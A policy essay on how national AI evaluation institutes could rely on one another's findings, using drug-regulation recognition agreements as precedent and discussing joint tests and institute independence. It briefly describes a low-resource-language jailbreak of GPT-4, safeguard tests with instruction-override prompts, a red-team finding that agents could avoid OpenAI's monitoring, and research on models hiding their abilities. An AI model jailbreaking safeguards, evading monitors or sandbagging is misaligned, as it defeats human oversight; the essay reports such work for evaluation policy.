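AI evaluation bodies will mostly have to rely on one another's findings, because few of them make decisions that another government could accept in place of its own. For example, if a minister reads a British report on a model and then lets the tax office use that model, the minister has made the decision.

To rely on the report, the ministry needs to know that it is getting the same model UK AISI tested. Even if the weights are the same, the developer may have changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything), the safeguards or the tools. For example, UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards reveal little about what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

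Not every difference makes a report useless. The table gives a rough guide to which findings survive a change.

| What changed after the test | Finding that the model can do something dangerous | Finding that it cannot | Finding that its safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Probably holds, but check | Retest | Retest |
| System prompt | Holds | Usually holds if testers elicited the ability well | Retest |
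| Safeguards | Holds, though users may find it harder to reach | Holds if the test was done without safeguards | Retest |
| Tools, or computing power per task | Holds unless the ability needed a tool that is gone | Retest if the model gets more of either | Retest |

An institute can more easily rely on another's finding that a model is dangerous than on a finding that it is safe. Once one institute has shown that a model can find serious flaws in software, another can usually accept that result for the same weights. A report that a model is safe needs much closer checking, although busy institutes would most like to rely on reports of this kind.

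### How an institute could check

The check is easy for an open-weight model. The institute computes a hash, a short code derived from the model's files, and compares it with the hash in the report. The two hashes will differ if even one number in the weights has changed. A separate hash can cover the system prompt and filter settings.

For a closed model, only the developer can compute the hash, so outsiders have to trust the one it reports. The institute should therefore ask for a signed list of every difference between the tested version and the one on sale, as the MHRA does for medicines. The WHO's procedure for diagnostic tests may be an even better example to follow, because test kits go through versions as software does. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* explains that a kit must keep the same regulatory version, product codes, manufacturing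 site, design, component suppliers and intended use. For a model, the equivalents would be the version number, the company hosting it, the safeguards and any outside tools.

The relying institute can then check the declaration with a set of secret prompts. The reference institute records how the model responds to them, and the relying institute sends the same prompts to the version on sale through an ordinary customer account, so that the developer cannot treat them differently. If an update visibly changes the response to 2 percent of prompts, a set of 150 randomly chosen prompts has about a 95 percent chance of catching the change (1 − 0.98^150). If the update affects only one prompt in 1,000, the chance falls to about 14 percent.

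A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the relying institute has to repeat each prompt or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Comparing probabilities detects smaller differences but requires grey-box access. The reference institute must record responses from both the version without safeguards and the version customers will get, or the relying institute will have nothing to compare.

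Matching answers are good evidence that nothing large has changed, but they would not expose a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. For a high-stakes decision, the relying institute should also rerun a sample of the original dangerous-capability tests. It can do that only if the tested version is still available. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers keep giving evaluators access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the work.

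### What a shareable report must contain

Most published evaluations are too brief for another government to rely on. A full report would need to state:

- the model's version, the dates of testing, and hashes of the weights and settings where possible
- the system prompt, safeguards, tools and internet access during the tests
- what access the evaluators had, for how long, and what the developer refused
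- the question that the evaluation was meant to answer
- the tasks, the number of attempts, the limits on time and tokens, and how evaluators tried to bring out the model's full ability
- the results with their margins of error, including runs that failed for technical reasons
- which results the evaluators produced themselves and which came from the developer or another institute
- who paid for the work, who saw drafts and what they asked to change
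- what has been removed from this copy, and on whose instructions
- which later changes would make the findings out of date

The last item should replace the MHRA's limits of two and ten years, since a developer may replace a model within months. For example, a report might state that its findings on hacking no longer apply once the model can use a new tool for running code.

Some of this is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, so the institute would write a public summary and a confidential full version. The WHO's restricted website, with its named readers and signed undertakings, is a sensible way to share the full version. The company's consent will be harder to get than it is for the WHO. A drug company agrees to share the WHO's report because it wants approval in another country. An AI developer can usually sell its model there already, so sharing brings it less benefit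 and some risk of leaks. An institute should therefore ask for consent when it negotiates access, before either side knows the results. Even then, a government could object to sharing, as the White House did in September 2026.

A relying institute also has to check for gaps in the reference institute's report. If the section on biological weapons is missing, for example, the relying institute should record that it has no finding on them, and not assume that the reference institute found nothing.

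### What still needs local testing

Language is the clearest case where another body's evaluation may not carry over. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) took harmful requests that the model nearly always refused in English and translated them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they tried several such languages for each request, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests. GPT-4 is long out of date and current safeguards may do much better, but tests run only in English cannot show that they do. A speaker of the language also has to judge the answers, because machine translation may hide a mistake or make nonsense look like dangerous advice.

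Infrastructure also differs between countries. A foreign institute may have tested whether a model can break into a simulated company network, but not into the billing system that most of a country's water utilities use. The country's own institute can build a copy of that system, disconnected from the real one, and test against it. It should also test the products its government buys, since a contractor may have added instructions, documents and tools that no foreign evaluator has seen.

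Other local questions require knowledge of the country more than expertise in AI, such as whether a model gives correct advice about national benefits, directs someone in crisis to a working phone number, or tells voters the right election date. A small institute can answer these questions well, and relying on another body for the expensive tests gives it more time for them. The WHO makes the same argument to drug regulators, and wants them to spend the time they save on monitoring side effects and checking medicines already in the country.

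### Private evaluators as reference bodies

Some of the best-informed evaluations now come from private organizations working inside AI developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

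OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Governments have good reasons to use this work. These evaluators can see things that no public body could find by querying a model, such as how a company supervises its agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test of that supervision by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since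 extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. A government with ten evaluators could hardly match this access, but it can read the public reports for free.

But METR is in a weaker position than a bank examiner, who works for the government and has legal authority. METR has access because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it, and neither company has promised to investigate a particular government's concerns. Even a narrow redaction may remove the detail another evaluator needs to judge a finding, a problem SAHPRA had with foreign drug reports. A report that arrives three months late also misses a good part of the short time a model is in use. Because METR works inside both companies, a weakness in its methods could affect what governments believe about two of the leading developers at once.

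Relying on private evaluators also carries the danger that the FSB described. If a law accepted a private evaluator's report as proof that a model was safe, developers would look for a lenient evaluator, and ministers would see less reason to pay for their own staff. Governments should use private reports as evidence and keep enough staff to question them. They could put METR or Apollo through the same blind tests as a public institute, and rerun a sample of the tests behind any important decision.

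The most useful legal change would be a modest requirement that developers give the government the unredacted version of any outside assessment, along with the agreement that set its scope. The government would then know what the evaluators were allowed to examine and what the company had removed, without placing its own staff inside the company.

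## Negotiating recognition agreements and running joint tests

An institute that relies on individual foreign reports has to obtain each one, check it and decide how far to trust it. Two governments can settle much of this in advance by signing a recognition agreement, in which each promises to accept a certain kind of finding from the other. The agreement can save work long after it is signed, but it may take many years to reach. The United States and the EU took 21 years to recognize each other's inspections of drug factories.

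### How the EU and the United States came to trust each other's inspectors

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. Its annex on medicines would have let each rely on the other's GMP inspections, but it never came fully into operation, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). EMA doesn't explain why, but the timetable was probably too short. The annex allowed three years to establish that the two inspection systems were equivalent, which would have required the FDA to examine 15 member states. The FDA later took five years to examine 28, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

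Two developments revived the plan. In 2012 Congress authorized the FDA to make such agreements, as RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals, reported. The FDA could now recognize a foreign inspectorate whose work it determined met US requirements. The regulators had also begun to cooperate. Over about seven years, according to PharmTech, FDA staff observed audits of Europe's national agencies, and the two sides inspected some factories jointly, divided up others and met regularly to compare plans and results.

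In March 2017 the EU and US amended the old annex. Many of its provisions took effect on March 2 and the rest on November 1, according to Pink Sheet's *EU, US Finally Agree On Mutual Recognition Of GMP Inspections*. The EU had only one regulator to assess and finished in June. The FDA had to assess the regulators of at least eight member states by November 1 and of all 28 by July 15, 2019.

The FDA recognized exactly eight inspectorates on November 1, its first recognitions of foreign inspectorates, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*. EMA's current list shows seven for that date because it omits the UK, which has since left the EU. The FDA added 12 countries in 2018 and the last eight in 2019, ending with Slovakia on July 11, four days before the deadline. Also on July 11, the EU stopped requiring importers to retest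 American medicines that the manufacturer had already tested. Companies therefore had a good reason to want the FDA to recognize every EU country.

Under the agreement, each side relies on the other's factual findings about a factory, as *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) explains for the FDA, but still decides for itself whether to approve the medicine. The agreement covers most ordinary medicines but not human blood or tissues, and the two sides have yet to decide whether to include vaccines. A joint committee keeps the list of recognized inspectorates and discusses disagreements about it, according to JD Supra. Either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time, and can leave the agreement or a single annex with six months' notice.

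The two sides have widened the scope slowly. They added veterinary medicines in May 2023, when the FDA had assessed 16 member states for these products. Assessing the other 11 took three more years. In 2023, the two sides also could not yet use each other's inspections in third countries, as EMA (2023) noted. Since October 1, 2025, after a pilot program, European regulators have been able to rely on FDA inspections in those countries case by case and postpone their own.

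There is less evidence of savings than one would expect. Before the agreement, the two sides sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record. The FDA says such duplication has been the exception since 2017. BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* put the number of registered drug factories in Europe at more than 1,000, which gives an idea of how many inspections the agreement could affect but not how many it has avoided. FDA inspectors still go to Europe often enough that a trade article, *Despite MRA*, discusses why. The article notes that the agreement excludes advanced therapies and medicines still in trials.

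Recognition also depends on who signed the agreement. British inspectors were among the first that the FDA recognized, but the UK now has its own agreement, which the FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* lists beside those with the EU and Switzerland.

### Cooperation without a treaty, and with one

Many of these inspectors already knew one another's methods through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). Its members vet applicants, work from a common GMP guide and train together. They do not have to accept one another's inspections, so joining is much less risky than signing a recognition agreement. The FDA applied in 2005 and joined in 2011, a year before Congress changed the law.

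PIC/S grew out of a 1970 treaty in which ten European countries agreed to recognize one another's factory inspections. EU law later prevented the treaty's EU members from admitting new countries, so in 1995 the inspectorates set up PIC/S as an informal arrangement between agencies, which needed no ratification. It has since spread to every inhabited continent.

The African Medicines Agency has taken the opposite course. It is meant to spare manufacturers from applying separately in 55 countries. African governments began a program to harmonize their rules in 2009 and decided in 2012 to build an agency on that program, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. They adopted the agency's founding treaty in 2019, the treaty came into force in 2021, and the agency began work in October 2025.

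By July 2026, 33 of the 55 countries had ratified the treaty. The agency's director general, Delese Mimi Darko, says in *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026) that countries must ratify to benefit from its approvals in the ordinary way. South Africa, which has one of the continent's strongest regulators, has not ratified. Darko blames most of the delay on parliamentary and legal procedures, but acknowledges that some national regulators feared losing authority. The agency now plans to concentrate on vaccines, complex products and medicines important to public health. It will start with the regulators at level 3.

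Money is another problem. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that the Seychelles had pledged $200,000, twice the required initial contribution. If all 33 countries paid the required $100,000, their contributions would total $3.3 million, less than a third of the €10 million that the European Commission granted in 2023 to help set up the agency. The agency is too new for anyone to judge its work, but its history is a reason not to make a treaty the first step for AI, because several generations of models would be released and replaced before enough parliaments had voted.

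### What happened when institutes ran the same test

The AI network resembles PIC/S more than it does the African agency. It is an informal group of institutes and has run three joint testing exercises. Singapore and Korea then went further on their own.

The first exercise took place in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On grade-school math problems, the model scored 6.5 percentage points lower in Singapore's test than in the American one, even though both tests used the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code and logs, and found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After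 they fixed these differences, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

The institutes also ran a reading test that included unanswerable questions. They deliberately wrote different prompts for this test, and the American institute, which put the most work into its prompts, got the highest score. The American institute alone tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

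All of the network's ten members except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, held in 2025. The institutes tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. Singapore ran the models in every language, and speakers of each language judged the answers.

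The main methodological problem was grading. A third model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 percent of them in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent. Typically the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful advice, and the automated grader marked the answer as acceptable because of the warning. Differences in local law were another problem. One prompt involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so for the Canadian graders the request no longer tested for misuse.

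The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Automated graders disagreed with humans more often than before, on 15 to 41 percent of tasks depending on the grader and the language. Sometimes the humans disagreed with each other about what was safe, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

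The UK led the other part, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, though UK AISI has since found that newer models do benefit from higher limits. More randomness in the output made one of the two models perform worse, but it is unclear which, because Seah and colleagues name one in their detailed analysis and the other in their key findings. Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

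The institutes mostly divided the work in these two exercises, so the exercises show little about whether two institutes working independently would reach the same result. Singapore and Korea tested that more directly. They agreed on a set of office and customer service tasks in which an agent handles sensitive data, and each built its own test environment. The first round covered 11 tasks and three models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model completed 39 percent of its runs correctly and safely in Singapore's environment but 8 percent in Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in the setup and in the software around the model.

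In June 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reported on a revised version with 12 tasks. The table gives the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
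| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five points of each other. These close matches are encouraging but not conclusive, because with about 60 runs behind each figure, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 18 points for a model that succeeds half the time. The 23-point gap for Model B is too large to be chance. It comes almost entirely from how well the model did the job, since both institutes found it safe in nearly every run.

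A rule about unfinished runs explains part of the remaining differences. On Korea's tasks, Singapore excluded 17 of 180 runs because they had hit its limit on steps, whereas Korea excluded none. If Singapore had counted those runs as failures, the two institutes' results would have been within two points of each other for all three models.

Other measures were less stable. On Korea's tasks, Model A ranked last in Singapore's environment and first in Korea's by the share of criteria for correct work it met. But both institutes found Model B the safest overall. A government could probably have relied on either institute for that conclusion, but not for a ranking of the models by competence.

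### What current agreements promise

The UK and US institutes came closest to shared evaluation early on. They signed an agreement in April 2024 and later that year jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But neither promised to accept the other's results in place of its own.

More recent agreements don't promise that either. On October 13, 2026, the UK and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. They will regularly exchange information on risks and methods, and share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In the announcement, "recognition" refers to companies' security practices. The UK's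 agreement with Australia is similar.

This is understandable, because the institutes have completed only some of the steps that led to the EU–US agreement.

| Step | Drug inspections | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard | GMP rules, with joint training through PIC/S | Guidance on automated tests of models |
| Seeing each other's work | Observed audits and joint inspections | Joint tests with shared code and logs |
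| Assessing each body | FDA review of 28 countries, EU review of the FDA | None |
| Limited scope | Factory inspections for listed products | No agreement yet |
| A way out | Own inspections at any time, six months' notice | No agreement yet |

The common standard is also limited in scope. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does not cover tests of safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, or the interpretation of results. Two institutes could therefore follow it and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

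### Terms for a first recognition agreement

A first agreement could cover one question, which is how well an open-weight model can attack computer networks. Institutes have already tested this together. They can get the model without anyone's permission, and a hash proves that they have the same one. The terms might be as follows:

1. The agreement applies to a fixed set of simulated attacks by open-weight models. It excludes closed models, safeguards and every other risk.
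2. Each institute accepts the other's result as if its own staff had produced it and does not routinely repeat the test. Each government decides for itself what to do about the result.
3. Both use the same tasks, the same scoring code and the same rule for unfinished runs. They may adapt prompts to the model, but must allow it an agreed minimum of attempts and tokens. The test network has no internet connection.
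4. Before the agreement takes effect, staff from each institute observe a complete evaluation at the other. Both then test the same five models without seeing each other's results. They must reach the same conclusion on all five and explain any gap of more than 10 points.
5. The testing institute sends its full report to named readers within ten working days, and says so if it has withheld anything.
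6. Either institute may test any model itself at any time. Each also repeats one in five of the other's evaluations, chosen at random.
7. A joint committee revises the tasks every six months. Recognition lapses after a year unless both sides renew it, and either can suspend it at once after a serious error or a security incident.

The third term follows the network's guidance that institutes should always score answers in the same way but may use different prompts when testing the most a model can do. The fourth is demanding but achievable, since only one of the six pairs of results from Singapore and Korea would have needed an explanation. The yearly renewal is much stricter than the EU–US terms because the tests go out of date faster than factory rules.

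The savings would be modest at first, since the institutes would spend several months on the trial and continue to repeat a fifth of the work. But if each can evaluate ten models a year and uses two of those evaluations to repeat the other's work, together they could cover 16 different models. Without an agreement, they might both test the same ten.

### Classified tests, trade secrets and rival governments

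Security classification is a problem even for this narrow agreement. If the simulated networks contained secret flaws, only staff with the right clearance could see the tasks, and some governments could not share them. The institutes should therefore use publicly known flaws, although this makes the tests somewhat less realistic. A result may also be classified after the test, for instance if it shows that a model can disable equipment in power stations. Under the fifth term, a government would not have to reveal such a result, but its partner would know that one was missing and could run its own test. The UK and Canada could share the result through Five Eyes channels, while Singapore and Korea would need to set up a secure channel.

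Joint tests of open-weight models avoid most commercial secrets. For closed models, the drug agreement offers a useful precedent. In August 2017, about ten weeks before they began to rely on each other's inspections, the EU and the FDA concluded a confidentiality commitment that let the FDA share trade secrets from its inspections with the EU. But the FDA collects that information under its legal powers, while an AI institute usually gets access to closed models by consent. A similar commitment for closed models would therefore need either the developer to join as a third party or both countries to pass a law.

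Rivalry between governments is harder to deal with. An institute may be lenient toward a model from its own country or exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's. The American center has said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). Every government does this to some extent, but a partner could reasonably wonder whether this advocacy affected the results. Repeating randomly chosen tests would help. The agreement could also state that an institute's result on a model from its own country does not count until the partner has repeated part of the test.

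A government could not stop the tests by withholding an open-weight model, but it could press an ally not to sign the agreement or to let it lapse. So two medium-sized countries that have already tested together, such as Singapore and Korea, would be better first partners than the United States and China. If those two would not recognize each other's results, they could still run the published tasks separately and compare scores.

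The main drawback of starting this way is that the agreement would leave out closed models such as Mythos 5, which worried governments most in 2026. Once the agreement had worked for a year, the institutes could add closed models one developer at a time, much as the FDA recognized the EU's member states one by one.

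## Keeping the body independent and its capacity from decaying

Recognition agreements and maturity levels depend on how well a body worked at its last assessment. A new minister, a budget cut or a few job offers from a developer can weaken the body within months. Drug regulators have had decades to build protections against this, yet even the FDA lost many of its staff and leaders in 2025.

### Independence from industry, ministers and promoters

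Drug regulators protect themselves from industry mainly through rules for individuals. American law makes it a crime for a federal official to work on a matter in which they have a financial stake, and the FDA restricts staff ownership of drug company shares. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes its experts' declarations of interests and limits their work accordingly. The WHO's fact sheet on independence covers the regulator itself, which must not answer to a manufacturer.

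Such rules do less about the jobs reviewers take after they leave. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the BMJ in 2016 that of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Some may have reviewed future employers' drugs leniently, or they may have had skills that few other employers would pay for. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

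India provides an example of commercial interference. In 2012 a parliamentary committee examined a sample of the central drug regulator's approvals and found that it had approved more than 30 drugs in under three years without trials on Indian patients. Medical experts in different cities had also submitted nearly identical recommendations. The committee concluded that manufacturers had written many of these and the experts had only signed them. An assessor who checked only that each file contained an expert opinion would have missed the manufacturers' involvement.

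An AI evaluation body needs similar rules, but they will limit its staff more. A drug reviewer who avoids a former employer's products can still review those from hundreds of other companies. If four developers make most of the models that matter, an evaluator who avoids one of them may miss a quarter of the work. A body could require new staff to sell their shares, keep them off a former employer's models for a year, and publish how many people the rule affects. A longer ban would exclude many of the people who know how these models work.

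Appointment rules help protect a regulator from ministers. The president of Brazil nominates the directors of the drug regulator, Anvisa, but the Senate must approve them. They serve fixed five-year terms, and the president cannot dismiss them at will. In December 2021 Anvisa approved a COVID-19 vaccine for young children. President Jair Bolsonaro, who opposed it, said he would publish the names of the officials responsible, and Anvisa's staff received threats. The agency's head, whom Bolsonaro had nominated, publicly challenged him to produce evidence of wrongdoing or issue a retraction, and served out his term.

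The American president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner at any time, so published reasons and appeals matter more in the United States. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's plan to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, published a statement that the evidence supported approval. In 2013 a federal judge called the secretary's decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction. In Europe, a company that disagrees with the EMA's scientific committee can ask for a re-examination led by different experts and later go to court.

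A government may also want to promote the products that its regulator judges. Until 2010, the European Commission's industry department oversaw medicines policy and the EMA. The Commission then moved both to its health department. Most AI evaluation bodies are similarly placed in departments that are supposed to help the technology sector grow. This has advantages, since those departments know the companies and can hire engineers. But an official whose minister is seeking investment from a developer has a reason to soften a bad report, even if nobody asks them to.

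### Staff cuts at the FDA

In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA, nearly a fifth of the total. It said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors. Peter Marks, who ran the center for vaccines and other biological products, resigned under pressure the next day. The center that reviews most drugs had five heads that year, one of whom retired three weeks after his appointment.

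Despite the upheaval, the FDA's drug center approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with 50 in 2024 and 37 in 2022. But approvals are a poor early measure of the cuts' effects, because the total depends on what companies submit, and they had submitted most of those applications before the cuts. Some decisions came late. The FDA told KalVista that it would miss the June deadline for deciding on the company's drug for a rare swelling disease because of a heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug in early July.

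Inspections suffered more. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, analyzed federal data later in 2025 and found that American inspections of foreign food factories had fallen to historic lows. The government had spared the inspectors, as promised, but had dismissed support staff who arranged their travel, and inspectors blamed the decline on that loss. An AI institute would make the same mistake if it kept its evaluators but cut its security team.

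None of this establishes that medicines became less safe, but harm of that kind takes time to appear. Downing, Shah and colleagues found that half of the first serious safety problems emerged more than four years after approval. A government that waits for such evidence will learn about the decline long after the experienced staff have left.

### Would the WHO notice?

The WHO can record a regulator's decline when it reassesses the regulator's level or when a listing as a WHO-Listed Authority comes up for renewal. It can also do so by removing the regulator from its lists. The scheduled checks are years apart, so they are better for detecting slow neglect than sudden cuts.

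The WHO listed the FDA in May 2024 for five years, so the next scheduled review is in 2029. The WHO's guidance allows an earlier review, but there is no public sign that it has started one for the FDA. It also did not reassess staffing before it put the United States on its interim list of medical device regulators in July 2026. If anything, the US withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect in January 2026, makes an early review harder.

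Removal would also be drastic. Many countries rely on the FDA's decisions, and they would immediately lose that reference because of problems that might affect only one of the agency's functions. A referee for AI evaluators would therefore need something milder and quicker. For example, it could mark a rating as "under review" whenever a body loses its director or a quarter of its technical staff, and remove the mark after a short check.

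### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. After President Trump took office, the institute narrowly avoided large staff cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The name in that headline never took effect. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on AI's commercial potential, Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. The center kept the task of looking for vulnerabilities.

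In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center, then replaced him within days. The department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies China's Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that Burns had lasted only four days in the job. Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had ousted Burns, and said many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The new director, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

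In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out Trump's executive order on frontier AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that the center already did.

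Fall resigned on July 20 after three months. A Commerce official said that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of the center. By the end of September the center had its third name in 16 months, which replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

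Reuters reported on October 12, citing The Information, that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios to co-manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Formally, the center still reports to the director of NIST.

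### Muted findings or more influence

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Some evidence supports the second view. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions, because coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem. The center also has little influence to lose, since it has only $10 million a year and no permanent director.

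The center's publications help to judge between these views. The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 since the June order. The center assessed Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, and NIST published the result in July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The center has also published guidance on handling incidents during testing and, in November, the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

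All three models are Chinese. The latest assessment of an American model on the list appears to date from 2024, so the center had stopped reporting on American models well before it was ordered to, though it was still testing them. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* cites NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations completed by the time it signed the agreements in May 2026. The public has seen only a handful of those evaluations.

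This pattern fits the critics' fear, because publishing findings only on foreign competitors helps promote American companies. But Khanna complained that the center had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan asked for such evaluations. A wish to protect American companies would not explain that omission, but caution or confusion about who must approve a report may. The critics' case will be much stronger if the center gets more money and staff at the White House and still publishes nothing about an American model.

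### The British and European arrangements

Neither of the other two leading bodies has the protections of a well-designed drug regulator.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Designation by the Commerce Secretary | Government decision | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Who can replace its head | The administration | The government | The Commission |
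| What else its host wants | Success for American AI companies | Growth in the British technology sector | A competitive European industry |
| How it gets unreleased models | Developers' consent, with White House pressure | Developers' consent | Developers' consent, unless the law turns out to cover them |
| Reasons and appeal | None required for its findings | None required for its findings | Written reasons for binding decisions, and review by EU courts |

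UK AISI is a directorate within the science and technology ministry, DSIT, so ministers can change its task or close it without asking Parliament. In February 2025, on the same day it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. So the ministry that tests Anthropic's models also seeks its business. The institute depends on Anthropic for access too, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with the company.

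UK AISI's record so far is better than this structure suggests. It published a detailed account of its own security failure in 2026, along with research in which its staff could not reliably spot models that were hiding their abilities. An institute that mainly wanted to look good would have published neither. But its candor depends on the present director and ministers, and admitting its own mistakes is easier than publishing a finding that could cost a developer money.

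The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis. The Commission could reorganize the office, but it could not drop the duties in the AI Act unless the European Parliament and the member states agreed. However, the office is part of the Commission, a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European companies to catch up. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The EMA has its own management board and scientific committee, so outsiders can see when the Commission departs from the scientists' opinion on a medicine. The AI Office has no such separation, so Commission officials could change an evaluator's conclusion without any public record.

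All three bodies could copy the EMA's arrangement without becoming separate agencies. A government could let the chief evaluator sign and date each finding and file it with the national auditor before passing it to the minister. The minister could still disagree, but only in writing. A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would make the events of April 2026 harder to repeat.

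### What to publish and what to classify

The June 2026 executive order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISSI leads the unclassified work.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A report on a model's hacking skills may describe flaws that nobody has fixed, and a report on biology may show an attacker which questions the model answers well. Classified tests can draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attacks, and are harder for developers to train for. A company may also show evaluators more if it trusts that its trade secrets will not become public.

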